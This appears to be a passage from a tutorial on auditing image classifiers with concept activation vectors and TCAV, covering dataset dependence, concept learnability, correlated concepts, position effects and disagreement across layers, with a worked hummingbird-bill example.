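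Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the model's training data. The auditor can check more directly by repeating the analysis on a second collection. She should train on CUB and test on the other collection, then do the reverse, and compare the directions and TCAV scores. If the results differ by more than sampling error, she has to limit her claim to one kind of photograph or find out what differs between the collections.

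### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "the model recognises bedrooms by their beds" suggests that the model detects beds first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the concepts in such explanations are at least easier to learn than the classes. They trained linear probes for the concepts on another ResNet18 and measured *normalised average precision*, which averages precision over all levels of recall and adjusts for differences in base rate.

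| Labelled data | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB attributes, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

For each of ten scene classes examined more closely, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", all five main concepts were harder to learn, including toilet and shower. The classifier may therefore recognise a bathroom without first detecting a toilet, and the explanation may only reflect what bathrooms usually contain.

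Low scores for concepts can have other causes, such as too few examples or wrong labels. Errors in CUB's attribute labels may explain part of the gap for birds. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that learnability is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. The auditor can compare her bill probe with a probe for "hummingbird", using the same layer and number of labels. If the hummingbird probe does much better, she has reason to suspect that the model recognises the bird without relying on the bill.

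### Concepts that occur together

When two concepts usually appear together, a direction trained for one tends to include the other. Suppose that a needle-shaped bill adds a vector **u** to the activations and being a hummingbird adds **v**. For the difference of means, the direction from unlimited photographs is

**u** + (share of hummingbirds among positives − share among negatives) × **v**

A researcher might estimate a model's direction for a visible bill by subtracting its mean activation on photographs without one (the negatives) from its mean on photographs with one (the positives). Assume that a visible bill adds **u** to the activation and a hummingbird adds **v**, and that **u** and **v** are perpendicular and equally long. If all the positives and 2% of the negatives are hummingbirds, the estimated direction is **u** + 0.98**v**, which is 44° away from **u** however many photographs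 she uses. The angle would fall to 27° if half of the negatives were hummingbirds without a visible bill, and to zero if all of them were.

Nicolson and colleagues tested this with Elements, a collection of computer-drawn shapes in which they control colour, shape and texture. When colour and shape were independent, the directions for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the similarity between the directions was slightly positive. When red and triangle appeared only together, the two directions were almost as similar as repeated directions for the same concept.

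Even the weaker association, in which only triangles could be red but they also came in other colours, produced a misleading TCAV score. "Red" got a high score for the class "striped triangle", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it could hardly have been relying on red.

The auditor can look for such overlaps by computing the cosine similarity between her bill direction and directions for related concepts, as Nicolson and colleagues recommend. They found that directions for mutually exclusive concepts often have negative similarity, so a direction for "red" can also mean "not blue".

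A stronger check is to test the probe on photographs that show only one of the two concepts. The auditor needs photographs of hummingbirds without a visible needle-shaped bill and of other birds with one. She could use some of the 99 rejected photographs for the first group and edited images for the second. The table gives invented figures for the share of photographs on which the probe outputs "yes".

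| | Needle-shaped bill visible | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbirds | 92% | 60% |
| Other birds | 45% | 3% |

On a balanced sample of CUB, this probe would score about 94% accuracy if nearly all positives were hummingbirds and nearly all negatives were other birds. On a balanced set of only hummingbirds, it would score 66%. With fifty photographs, the interval around the 60% would run from 46% to 72%, which is narrow enough to reveal the problem. A thousand more ordinary photographs would barely help, because few of them would show a hummingbird without its bill.

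### Position in the image and choice of layer

If the positive examples usually show the concept in one place, the direction may depend on that place. In a convolutional network, activations form a grid that roughly follows the image, with a list of numbers at each point. Nicolson and colleagues split the concept direction into the same grid and measured the length of the vector at each point, which they call the *spatial norm*. The average norms were even across the grid when stripes appeared anywhere in the positive examples, but much larger on the left when the stripes were always on the left.

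The position of the stripes in the training images also affected TCAV scores. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", directions trained on left-hand stripes scored high, while those trained on right-hand stripes often scored no differently from random directions. This dependence on position is a fault only if the auditor wants a direction for the concept in general. If she wants to know whether the model treats the two sides differently, she can train one direction for each side.

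The auditor averages the patch vectors of her vision transformer, which removes the spatial grid, but each vector may still carry information about its patch's position. Nicolson and colleagues found preliminary evidence of position-dependent directions in transformers. Spatial norms can't display these directions in a transformer, but she can mirror her test photographs and see whether the probe's answers change. She can reuse her existing labels because mirroring a photograph doesn't change whether a bill is needle-shaped.

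Directions from different layers can also give conflicting results. Let f be the function that turns the activations **a** of one layer into those of a later layer. The directions **v**₁ and **v**₂ have the same effect on the model if, for every input,

f(**a** + **v**₁) = f(**a**) + **v**₂

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with every step of **v**₁. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition. Even when the researchers searched directly for the best **v**₂ in a ResNet-50, some difference remained.

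In Elements, the TCAV scores for "cross" suggested a positive influence on one class in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the probes for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer. To measure such disagreement, Nicolson and colleagues took the share of layers in which a concept scores higher than random directions and computed

consistency = |2 × (share − 0.5)|

The score is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so most results were fairly consistent across layers. But 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for the ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower.

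The auditor should therefore report a separate TCAV score for each of several layers. If "needle-shaped bill" scores above random directions in nine of her 12 layers and below them in three, the consistency is 0.5. If the intervals at those layers are already narrow, more photographs won't make the scores agree, and she can't describe the bill's influence on the model with a single score.
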